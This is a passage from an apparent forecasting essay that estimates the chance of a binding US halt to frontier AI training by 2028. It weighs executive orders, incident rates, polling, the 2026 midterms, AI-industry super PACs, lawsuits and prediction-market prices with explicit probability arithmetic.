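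Voluntary commitments could also make a pause less likely by giving officials a milder alternative. In May, Ball and Frazier recommended voluntary testing partly because they thought it was the approach most likely to prevent mandatory testing. After the September accord, Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Duball (2026) concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country would stick to self-regulation. The administration circulated a draft order that went modestly further by creating a self-regulatory body for frontier developers, but The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* that the order had stalled.

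A third possibility is that the government is pursuing industrial policy, using its control over access to favour certain companies and secure the best models for itself. Trump has suggested a public stake in leading AI companies. A presidential memorandum of 5 June told security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Conner worries that a president could approve one company's release and hold back a competitor's. A government that owns shares in AI companies and depends on their products would lose money and capability in a pause.

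There is evidence for all three readings, so weighting them is better than choosing one. The figures in the table are judgements that start from the usual 2 percent.

| Reading | Weight | Chance of a pause if it is right | What would support it in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step towards a pause | 25% | 4% | Vetting reaches training runs |
| A substitute for a pause | 45% | 1.4% | Companies meet their deadlines and Congress loses interest |
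| Industrial policy | 30% | 1.6% | Officials take stakes or steer access to favoured firms |

The weighted average is 0.25 × 4 + 0.45 × 1.4 + 0.30 × 1.6 = 2.1 percent. A year of unprecedented intervention barely changes this estimate because some of its effects raise it and others lower it. Giving the first reading a weight of 60 percent and splitting the rest equally between the other two would produce an estimate of 3 percent.

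### From incidents to a probability

Garekar judged in September that major AI legislation or international cooperation was unlikely before a major incident. If the same is true of a pause, most of its probability depends on two quantities: how often serious incidents happen, and how often one leads to a binding halt. If incidents arrive at a steady rate of *r* a year and each leads to a halt with probability *q*, the chance of at least one halt in *t* years is

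P = 1 − exp(−*rqt*).

How often incidents happen and how likely one is to lead to a halt both depend on what counts as an incident. Break-ins that do no lasting damage are common and seldom lead to a halt, while a disaster that kills many people would be very rare but much more likely to cause one. Forecasters should therefore estimate the chance of a halt from each type separately and add up the results.

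The second quantity, *q*, is easier to judge in parts, one for each condition of the reference question. Each percentage below is again a judgement, and assumes that the earlier conditions are met.

| Incident | Per year | Binding order | Reaches training | Two developers | Lasts 90 days | Halt per incident (*q*) | Added over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into outside systems, with little lasting harm | 4 | 5% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 0.08% | 0.6 points |
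| AI disrupts hospitals, payments or power for days | 0.15 | 60% | 30% | 60% | 50% | 5.4% | 1.6 points |
| AI causes many deaths | 0.01 | 90% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 35% | 0.7 points |

The last column adds up to about 3 points, and the formula gives 2.9 percent, counting only halts that follow an incident. More than half of that comes from the middle row, whose rate is hard to estimate because no incident quite like that had happened by December 2026. If such incidents happened once every two years instead of once in nearly seven, that row alone would contribute about 5 points.

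The earlier invented example gave a 70 percent chance of a pause after a major accident. The events of 2026 suggest that this is too high for any accident short of a catastrophe. Officials may well issue an order, but the powers they can use most easily apply to releases rather than development.

Estimating *q* directly from the record doesn't work while the record contains no halts. Suppose a forecaster counts 20 incidents in one year. With the Jeffreys prior, *q* is 0.5 / 21, or 2.4 percent. Multiplying by 20 incidents a year gives a hazard of 0.48 a year, or a 61 percent chance of a pause within two years. Nearly all of that comes from the half event the prior adds, as in the calculation from the 2023 letter. Counting smaller incidents too lowers *q* and raises the incident rate, so their product hardly changes.

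A new incident should usually change both *r* and *q*. The Hugging Face attack raised *r* because it showed that such events were more common than many people had assumed, and the response lowered *q* because it showed that officials could tolerate one. Forecasters who update only *r* will raise their estimates after every alarming report. The only binding order in 2026 came within days of its trigger, so if an incident has produced no order or draft after about three months, forecasters can stop expecting it to cause a halt by itself.

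Panels of forecasters can estimate *q* with conditional questions, such as "If an AI system disrupts a US power grid for at least two days before July 2028, will the reference question resolve yes?" They can also estimate the chance of a pause if no such event occurs, but the difference between the two answers probably overstates the incident's effect. If AI can bring down a power grid, models are probably more capable and voters more frightened than if it can't, so a pause would be more likely even if the grid stayed up.

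### Ranking executive actions

Executive actions range from pledges a company can abandon to orders backed by criminal penalties. The ratios below are judgements. As with bills, forecasters should apply only the ratio for the latest step.

| Action | Ratio | Example in 2026 | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge without dates | 0.8 to 1.1 | The accord of 29 September | Whether officials cite it as a reason not to regulate |
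| Voluntary pledge with deadlines | 0.9 to 1.2 | The meeting of 3 December | What happens to a company that misses one |
| Subpoenas about safety incidents | 1 to 1.3 | The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry | Whether the agency seeks limits on development |
| Request to delay or stagger a release | 1 to 1.4 | GPT-5.6 | Whether officials threaten an order |
| Mandatory vetting before release | 1.3 to 2.5 | None published | Whether it covers internal use |
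| Binding order against one released model | 1.3 to 2.5 | The June directive | Whether other companies get the same letter |
| Binding order halting one company's training | 8 to 25 | None | The legal basis, and whether the company sues |
| Signed order halting training at several companies | 30 to 100 | None | Whether a court suspends it |

The estimated probability of a pause rises most when an order first applies to training, because officials would then have used a power that none of the 2026 measures tested. Even a signed order covering several companies would raise an estimate of 2 percent only to between 38 and 67 percent, because a judge could suspend the order or the president could drop it in exchange for a new pledge before the ninetieth day.

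The 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor is an easy early test. If every company meets it, that mildly supports the view that the accord is a substitute for regulation. If a company misses it and the White House says nothing, the pledge means little. If officials instead responded with an "is informed" letter, that would be more informative, because they would be using the law to enforce a safety promise. The letter would still fall far short of halting training unless it covered the models the company was building.

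## Polls, elections, campaigns and lawsuits

Most Americans want the government to do more about AI, but few choose a member of Congress on that issue. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that, on 19 and 20 July 2026, 28 percent of 1,100 likely voters named threats to democracy as their top issue, 27 percent the economy, 16 percent immigration and 13 percent healthcare. That leaves 16 percent for all other issues combined, including AI.

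Polls that ask about one issue at a time get much stronger answers than polls that make people choose between issues. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from Election Day in which 42 percent of registered voters called limiting data-center construction very important or the most important issue to them. The two kinds of result are compatible, because a person can call ten issues very important but has only one vote. Polls that make people choose are more useful for forecasting, because a senator can safely ignore a majority that votes on other issues.

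### From "regulation" to "pause"

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed largely the same panel of adults twice in 2026, asking whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. In the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65 percent of 1,330 people answered "too little" between 17 February and 20 March, and 68 percent of 1,320 did between 16 June and 19 July. The rise is within sampling error, even though Anthropic had revealed Mythos and the government had forced two models offline between the surveys. Opposition to "new data centers in your area" rose from 49 to 61 percent, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance.

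The table shows how answers change with the choices on offer.

| Question | People asked | Dates in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the government done too little to regulate AI? (Annenberg) | 1,320 adults | 16 June to 19 July | 68% too little, 8% too much |
| Should rules put protecting the public or promoting innovation first? (Fox News) | 1,002 registered voters | 15 to 18 May | 80% public, 19% innovation |
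| Is AI developing too fast? (AP-NORC) | US adults | September | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation? (AI Policy Institute) | 1,007 likely voters | 10 to 11 June | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation? (AI Policy Institute) | The same | The same | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| A temporary ban or mandatory standards? (AI Policy Institute) | The same | The same | 21% ban, 66% standards |

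The last three rows come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The ban would have barred systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, so it closely resembles a pause. Voters preferred the ban to no rules by a wide margin, but preferred standards to the ban by three to one. Yet 82 percent of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this one mentioned neither a drawback nor an alternative. A campaigner for a pause could accurately cite the 82 or the 63 percent, while a lobbyist against one could cite the 21 percent.

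Questions about speed fall somewhere in between. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report the 64 percent figure, while Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a different September poll in which only half of voters said AI was moving too fast. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want a law against it, or may just want companies to slow down voluntarily. The same ambiguity affects Transformer's December poll, headlined *Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown*. "Slowdown" could mean the pacing that Amodei proposed, which would let training continue. The next president will also take office after the reference question's deadline for a pause to begin.

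Some of these polls come from organisations with a stake in the debate. The AI Policy Institute campaigns on the subject it polls about, and it recruited its respondents from online panels that anyone can join. Its results on regulation in general are close to those of Fox News and Annenberg, so its sponsorship probably had little effect on them. Annenberg did not ask about a ban, which makes the 63 and 21 percent harder to check. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette found over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Forecasters should check who paid for a poll like these and read the full question before using the number.

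Democrats and Republicans disagree less about AI than about most subjects. In the spring, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 40 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, 18 percent disapproved and 42 percent weren't sure. He could therefore change course without contradicting most of his voters.

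Polls showing majority support for regulation appear every month whether or not a pause is coming, so another one has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A ratio of 1.3 to 2 would be reasonable if AI became one of the three issues that voters most often name unprompted. The share of respondents who prefer a halt even when the poll offers standards as an option is also worth tracking.

### Whether policy follows opinion

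In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) checked whether the US government adopted each of 1,779 proposed policy changes within four years. Pollsters had asked the public about these changes between 1981 and 2002. The government adopted about 30 percent of the changes with narrow majority support and about 43 percent of those with 80 percent support, so the odds of adoption were about 1.8 times as high at the higher level of support.

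The preferences of richer people and organised groups mattered more. A change happened 18 percent of the time when one in five people at the 90th percentile of income favoured it and 45 percent of the time when four in five did, which multiplies the odds by 3.7. The rate rose from 16 percent when interest groups strongly opposed a change to 47 percent when they strongly supported it, multiplying the odds by 4.7. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the preferences of richer people and interest groups, those of people on middle incomes had almost no separate effect.

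Critics think that last result understates ordinary people's influence. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) reports that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) argues that the statistical model could understate the public's influence because the two groups' preferences are so closely correlated. The critics mostly dispute the comparison between rich and middle-income people, not the finding about interest groups, so the dispute matters less for forecasting a pause than it might seem.

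*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) estimated support for 39 policies in each US state. States with more support for a policy were much more likely to have it, but state policy matched the majority's wishes only about half the time. An issue's prominence was one of the strongest influences on whether policy matched majority opinion. Legislators find it harder to disappoint the majority when voters are paying attention.

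A pause is popular, at least in some wordings, but wealthy companies would fight it. Taken at face value, the ratios from Gilens and Page imply that the gain from overwhelming public support (1.8) would not make up for the loss from determined lobbying (4.7). Those ratios are averages across many obscure proposals, so a very prominent issue could do better. AI companies also disagree about regulation, and Anthropic pays for campaigns in favour of binding rules, but none of the leading developers has campaigned for a law that would halt its own training. Public pressure is therefore more likely to produce standards, which most voters say they prefer, than a pause.

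### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. With some races still uncalled the next morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they could end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. With those totals, overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, fewer than under any of the majorities considered earlier.

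Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, with tough standards and mandatory approval of the most powerful models, and thinks Trump might sign it. Neither measure would stop training. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, add that Democrats won with little consensus on AI and will probably divide over it. A ratio of 1.2 to 1.5 seems fair for the change of control, and would raise a 2 percent estimate to between 2.4 and 3 percent. A forecaster who already expected Democrats to win should raise the estimate less.

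Commentators disagree about how much AI affected the result. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But an exit poll can't show how those people would have voted without that concern, and many who were angry about data centers were probably going to vote Democratic anyway.

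Ohio's Senate race is perhaps the best evidence that AI as a campaign issue affected election results. Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his campaign, called his opponent Jon Husted "the face of data centers", and won. But Democrats also won in states where AI was a smaller issue, so Brown might have won without it.

### Campaign groups and their win rates

Three sets of campaign groups spent heavily on AI issues. Most worked through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

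| Groups | Main supporters | Aim | Record in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | One federal law that overrides the states' | Lost the three competitive races it picked, by Gage's count |
| Public First network | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
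| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making AI companies' money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they targeted lost |

By 6 November, Leading the Future's side had spent $27.9 million and the other two $44.4 million, according to Gage. Larger totals in the press measure different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI developers and individual donors gave to industry-affiliated groups, including money the groups had not yet spent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reaches $250 million by adding the cryptocurrency industry's groups.

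White shows why a group's win rate is a poor measure of its influence. The crypto and AI super PACs were undefeated in races their candidates were always going to win, while most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. A group that backs 18 candidates who each have a 97 percent chance of winning and two who each have an even chance should expect about 18.5 wins out of 20, or 92 percent, even if its money has no effect. A better measure is the number of close races won beyond what forecasts predicted before the group started spending.

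The same doubt applies to perfect records against targets. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance claimed 11 defeats in total, but both lists include Husted, so they had 10 different targets. If each target had a 70 percent chance of losing anyway and the races were independent, all 10 would lose only 3 percent of the time. If a wave year raised each chance to 90 percent, all 10 would lose 35 percent of the time. A Democratic wave could explain every defeat except that of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

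Public First's results also suggest that party mattered more than AI. The network backed candidates of both parties for the same reason, and they mostly won or lost with their parties. In a Florida House race, the Republican it backed lost to a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) likewise reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Hashim counts that South Carolina contest as the only competitive race Leading the Future entered, while Gage counts three.

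Many of the advertisements had little to do with AI, so voters who responded to them weren't expressing a view on it. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

Politicians may still draw conclusions from the results. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported before the vote that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less from now on. If they do, the campaign will have made regulation easier to pass, even if it didn't change who won any race. The effect on the chances of a pause is smaller, because the best-funded groups on the winning side want rules rather than a pause.

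### Votes on data centers

The clearest votes were on data centers. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 41 local ballot measures, and all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, went against data centers. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five of its communities, including Piqua and Urbana, approved outright bans, and four others banned centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Some of the votes in Illinois were only advisory.

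These results are strong evidence that people don't want a data center nearby, but much weaker evidence that they want AI development to stop. Trapnell lists electricity, water, land and noise among voters' complaints. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57 percent would ban local data centers if the alternative was centers with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent would if the alternative was centers with safety standards and job protections.

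State governments could go further. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had urged her predecessor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in US data-center capacity. Such moratoria would slow the growth of computing power but wouldn't count as a pause under the reference question. They might even reduce demand for a pause by giving worried voters a different restriction. A likelihood ratio of 1 to 1.1 is enough for another set of local bans.

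### Judging a campaign by what it changes

Campaigners report many kinds of success, but most are too far from a binding decision to affect the forecast much. The ratios below are judgements and assume each event was not already expected.

| Success | What it changes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| More signatures on a petition | The length of a list | 1 to 1.02 |
| An endorsement from someone without office | Who else feels able to speak | 1 to 1.1 |
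| A large protest | News coverage, and possibly an issue's prominence | 1 to 1.1 |
| A major new donor | What the campaign can afford next year | 1 to 1.15 |
| A pledge from a candidate who then wins | One future vote, if the winner keeps the pledge | 1 to 1.2 |
| A legislator's switch from opposing a pause to voting for one | One actual vote, and perhaps those of colleagues | 1.1 to 1.5 |

A pledge from a safe-seat Democrat who already sponsors AI bills adds no evidence, but the same pledge from a Republican committee chair would be stronger evidence than the ratio in the table reflects. If a donor pays for a protest where a candidate signs a pledge, only the pledge needs a ratio.

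A growing membership, a well-attended rally or a famous supporter would show that the Team Human campaign can organise, but the forecast should change only when legislators do something they would otherwise have avoided. New cosponsors in the districts where it campaigned would be evidence of that if there were fewer in similar districts where it didn't. Without this comparison, the campaign could claim credit for legislators who would have signed on anyway.

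AI company staff who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill took a larger risk than most petitioners, because the bill could halt their own work and their employers may resent the endorsement. They also know more than the public about what the companies are building. But they have no vote in Congress, and staff had been warning about AI in public for years before the bill existed. A ratio of 1.05 to 1.2 is about right for the endorsement. A higher ratio would be justified if the signers included the people who run the training, or if the signers refused to start a training run.

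### How a lawsuit could stop training

A lawsuit could lead to a pause as well as signal one. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

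To get an injunction that lasts, the plaintiffs would have to succeed at several stages.

1. *The right to sue.* Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff and resources to fight it.
2. *A valid claim.* The companies can ask the judge to dismiss the case. They will probably argue that a legislature should decide whether to halt an industry, and California judges can refuse to use this law to settle complex questions of economic policy.
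3. *A preliminary injunction.* A trial could be years away, so the plaintiffs would need a temporary order first. The judge would weigh how likely they are to win against the harm to each side of waiting. They would normally also have to post a bond to cover the companies' losses if the order proved wrong, and few nonprofits could afford a realistic one.
4. *Survival on appeal.* The companies would immediately ask a higher court to suspend the order. A halt that lasted only until then would fail the 90-day test.

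The most important ruling would be an appeals court's refusal to suspend an injunction against training. A decision to let the case go ahead would matter much less, because it would mean only that the plaintiffs might have a claim if everything they allege is true. But it would let them demand internal documents and question executives under oath, and damaging evidence could influence Congress long before a verdict.

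The reference question counts only federal measures, so it would resolve no even if a California state judge stopped training at all five companies for a year. State judges normally hear claims under state law, and defendants based in California generally can't move such a case to federal court just because the plaintiffs come from elsewhere.

A rough calculation shows how small this route is. Suppose the case has a 50 percent chance of surviving dismissal, then a 4 percent chance of producing an injunction by the end of 2028. Give such an injunction a 50 percent chance of stopping training at two or more companies, and a 35 percent chance of then lasting 90 days. Each figure is a judgement that assumes success at the earlier stages. Together they give

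0.50 × 0.04 × 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.0035, or 0.35 percent.

If such an order would have a 15 percent chance of coming from a federal court, the suit adds only about 0.05 percentage points to the probability for the reference question. The larger figure applies to forecasts of a halt by any American authority.

California filed its own suit against OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Unlike Public Citizen, the state can point to a specific incident, and its attorney general does not have to show a loss of money or property under the unfair competition law. But the case concerns one company, so even a complete halt to OpenAI's training would fail the two-developer test.

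States often settle cases like this in exchange for money and promises about future conduct. A settlement that required better safeguards would barely change the forecast. One that barred OpenAI from training above some level until an outside auditor approved should raise the odds of a pause by a factor of perhaps 1.2 to 1.5, because other states could copy the terms and the companies might then ask Congress for a single national rule.

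## Prediction markets and forecasting panels

A forecaster who has weighed the speeches, bills, orders and polls can compare their estimate with those from prediction markets and forecasting panels. On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. Members of a forecasting panel each state a probability, and the organiser combines these into one figure.

### From bets and judgements to a single figure

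A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of 13 cents, someone who puts the chance at 20 percent expects to gain 7 cents by buying, and someone who puts it at 5 percent expects to gain 8 cents by betting against it. Their trades move the price until buyers and sellers roughly balance, so people treat a price of 13 cents as a probability of 13 percent.

A contract's price can fairly be read as a probability only if people bet on what they believe. Astral Codex Ten reproduces an argument by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, that informed traders can keep making money only if others are willing to lose it. Some of the losers are naive, and some subsidise a market to learn from it. Others are hedgers, who accept a loss on average in return for insurance. For example, an investor with a large stake in chip makers might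 pay 8 cents for a contract on an AI pause while believing the chance was 5 percent, because the contract would pay out just as the shares collapsed. Enough buyers like that would keep the price above the real probability.

Panels avoid this problem because nobody has to buy anything, but the organiser has to choose how to combine the answers. Metaculus takes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. If five people answer 1, 1, 2, 3 and 40 percent, the median is 2 percent and the ordinary average is 9.4 percent, so the choice matters a lot for rare events. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of a research project in the US intelligence agencies' forecasting tournaments, uses forecasters with the best records. The project's researchers also pushed the combined figure away from 50 percent, on the theory that people are too cautious because each has only part of the evidence. Squaring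 the odds, for example, turns 20 percent into 6 percent.

### The closest figures

None of the figures below is a forecast of a binding American halt to AI training. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company or* (2025) concerns a takeover, which might even speed up training. *Forecasted Questions*, from the forecasting panel run by the research organisation RAND, covers a federal law regulating AI in any substantive way. Orrery's *The market moved* tracks a Polymarket contract on whether the government would take a second Anthropic model away from the public.

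| Event | Site | Date | People or money | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A global pause on cutting-edge research due to regulation, by 2025 | Manifold | February 2025 | Play money | 1% |
| An international pause on large training runs, in effect on 1 January 2028 | Manifold | February 2025 | Play money | 5% |
| One of three companies announces a pause on large runs before 2026 | Metaculus | November 2025 | 85 forecasters | 2.5% |
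| The US government takes control of an AI company or project before 2029 | Metaculus | November 2025 | 82 forecasters | 20% |
| A federal law regulating AI before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | December 2025 | A panel | 1% |
| One of four companies pauses any AI research for safety before 2027 | Kalshi, via Solflare | June 2026 | About $27,000 by early 2026 | 13% |
| The government removes public access to another Anthropic model in 2026 | Polymarket, via Orrery | July 2026 | $10,400 | 31% |
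| Anthropic pauses training by the end of October | Polymarket, via 24/7 Wall St. | 10 October 2026 | Unknown | 40% |

The first two are the closest in subject and the oldest. Five of the eight predate the order against Anthropic's models, the Hugging Face attack and the Sanders-Casar bill, so they are mainly useful as a record of what people expected before 2026.

The market prices are based on very little trading. Traders had put $27,000 through the AI-pause contract in more than a year. *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) puts Kalshi's total trading at about $142 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the exchange handles $27,000 in about a second and a half.

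Prices in such small markets can swing widely. The Manifold market that copied Metaculus' criteria on a company pause fell from 12 percent with 57 traders to 4 percent with 59 about three weeks later. Much of the gap between Manifold and Metaculus on this question may therefore have been noise. Explanations of small movements are even less reliable. Orrery's page described a change of 0.0 points in the Polymarket contract as a slight rise and suggested that traders might be "reading new information".

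RAND's 1 percent is also hard to interpret because the panel's consensus was the same on 6 June 2025, with almost seven months left, as in early December, with 26 days left. At a constant hazard rate, 1 percent in seven months corresponds to about 3 percent over two years, while 1 percent in 26 days corresponds to about 25 percent. Rounding probably explains part of this, since a panel that thinks a law nearly impossible may end up at 1 percent whatever the deadline. By contrast, the same panel's consensus on new US export controls on AI chips, cloud computing or model weights in 2025 fell from 56 percent at the end of July to 10 percent in December as the deadline approached.

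### Forty percent in October

Polymarket advertised the 40 percent figure in a post on X on the morning of 10 October 2026. 24/7 Wall St. told investors in AI infrastructure that the figure was far too high to ignore because traders had real money at risk. But Polymarket's post didn't include the contract's rules or the amount traded, so readers couldn't tell whether 40 percent reflected thousands of bets or a handful. The cause of the price is also unclear. Amodei had called for a slower pace four weeks earlier, and some traders may have expected his company to slow down first.

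Anthropic did delay a training run, but too late for the October deadline. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's disclosure on 30 November that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, "from November to January". He wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anyone who bought at 40 cents should have lost the whole stake, unless the rules also counted some smaller interruption.

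The same delay might still satisfy Kalshi's contract, which covers a pause in training any single model before 2027. Traders could dispute this because Amodei wrote "delayed", while the blog post quoting him was headed "Paused". They could also point to OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack. No government ordered either the delay or the pause, so an AI-pause contract could pay out in 2026 without any change in the prospects of a binding halt.

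Even a trader who believed the 40 percent should barely have changed their forecast for the reference question. Suppose the trader puts the chance of a government-imposed pause at 2.5 percent if Anthropic stops voluntarily and 1.7 percent if it doesn't. Raising the chance of a voluntary stop from 10 to 40 percent then moves the forecast from 1.78 to 2.02 percent, about a quarter of a percentage point. The forecast might even need to fall, because an official who agreed with David Sacks that companies need nobody's permission to slow down could cite Anthropic's delay as proof that no law was needed.

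The essay that disclosed the delay also contained a proposal more relevant to a government-imposed pause. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted regulation to slow AI by "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Such a law could stop training runs, although Amodei still opposed a general pause. Someone who followed only the contract's price would have missed the proposal.

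### Long shots and distant deadlines

Prediction markets tend to overprice unlikely events. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025) examined more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that people who bought contracts costing less than 10 cents lost about 60 percent of their money. At that rate, ignoring fees, a 5-cent contract pays out about 2 percent of the time. Most of the contracts concerned sports, prices and other things that happen often, so the size of the bias may be different for an AI pause, but the direction is probably the same.

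The bias is worse when the deadline is further away. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found that prices were reasonably accurate shortly before a contract ended, but that long before then, unlikely events were overpriced and likely ones underpriced. They attribute this to bets tying up money that could earn a return elsewhere.

Suppose a trader is certain that no pause will happen within two years and could earn 4 percent a year in a savings account. A "no" contract that pays $1 in two years is worth 1 / 1.04² = 92.5 cents to this trader today. The trader won't pay more than that, so the price of a "yes" can stay at 7.5 cents even if everyone is sure the answer is no. A two-year "yes" price of 7 cents is compatible with a true probability anywhere from zero to 7 percent, which covers most of the starting range for the reference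 question. Some exchanges reduce this problem by paying interest on open positions.

Traders in a small market earn little by correcting a mistaken price. Someone who stakes $500 on "no" at 95 cents makes about $26 after two years, which hardly pays for an hour of reading legislation. Anyone willing to lose a few thousand dollars could push up the price of "yes", perhaps to get a headline.

Traders also have to guess how the exchange will rule. On Polymarket, users propose outcomes and other users can challenge them. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes "dispute hunting", which can delay payment on results that many users consider settled. An order to halt training would give users many grounds for a dispute, because a court might suspend it or a company might claim it had planned to stop anyway. The price of a "yes" could then stay well below $1 for weeks after the halt began.

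### Why the figures are still worth having

Combining people's forecasts works well because the squared error of the average forecast can never exceed their average squared error, and it is smaller whenever they disagree. Better methods of combining add to this advantage. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) reports that the Good Judgment Project's combined forecasts beat the tournament's official control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. The control group was itself a crowd, so most people working alone would have done even worse.

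In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or forecasting panels and had them forecast 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the panel's answers. But panels whose members worked in teams beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the combined forecast for excessive caution. The panels' advantage was largest early in long-running questions, which is where a forecaster of an AI pause in December 2026 would be.

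Still, most questions in those tournaments closed within a year, and few concerned events as rare as this one. Skilled panels have also misjudged AI badly. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. That forecast was about technology, not politics, but people who expect slow progress will probably also expect few of the scares that might lead to a pause.

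Traders have a mixed record on federal action against an AI company. When the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, traders cut their odds of the company reaching a $500 billion valuation in 2026 from 90 to 76 percent, then raised them to 83 within days, according to Astral Codex Ten. They were right to stay calm, because by June investors valued the company at nearly twice that amount. But they also gave the designation only a 28 percent chance of surviving in court, and an appeals panel upheld it in September. That suggests caution about assuming that judges will quickly strike down an order against AI developers, though one result doesn't prove the 28 percent estimate wrong.

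### Translating a nearby question

Forecasters who start from a probability given for a different event have to adjust it for differences in the deadline, the actor and the strictness of the conditions. The Polymarket contract on a second Anthropic model is a reasonable starting point because it at least involves a decision by the US government. The adjustments below are judgements, apart from the arithmetic.

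| Step | Calculation | Expected orders |
|---|---|---|
| Price in July 2026, with about half a year left | −ln(1 − 0.31) | 0.37 |
| Extend the deadline to two years | 0.37 × 4 | 1.48 |
| Allow for the months without a second order | × 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Include orders against other developers | × 1.5 | 1.11 |
| Require a halt to training, at two developers, for 90 days | × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.40 | 0.018 |

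The first step turns the price into an expected number of orders by inverting the hazard formula. The halving is necessary because traders set the price within weeks of the June order, when another seemed likely, but none had followed by early December. The last row reuses the shares given earlier for a minor break-in by AI agents. An expected 0.018 orders gives a probability of 1 − exp(−0.018), or 1.8 percent.

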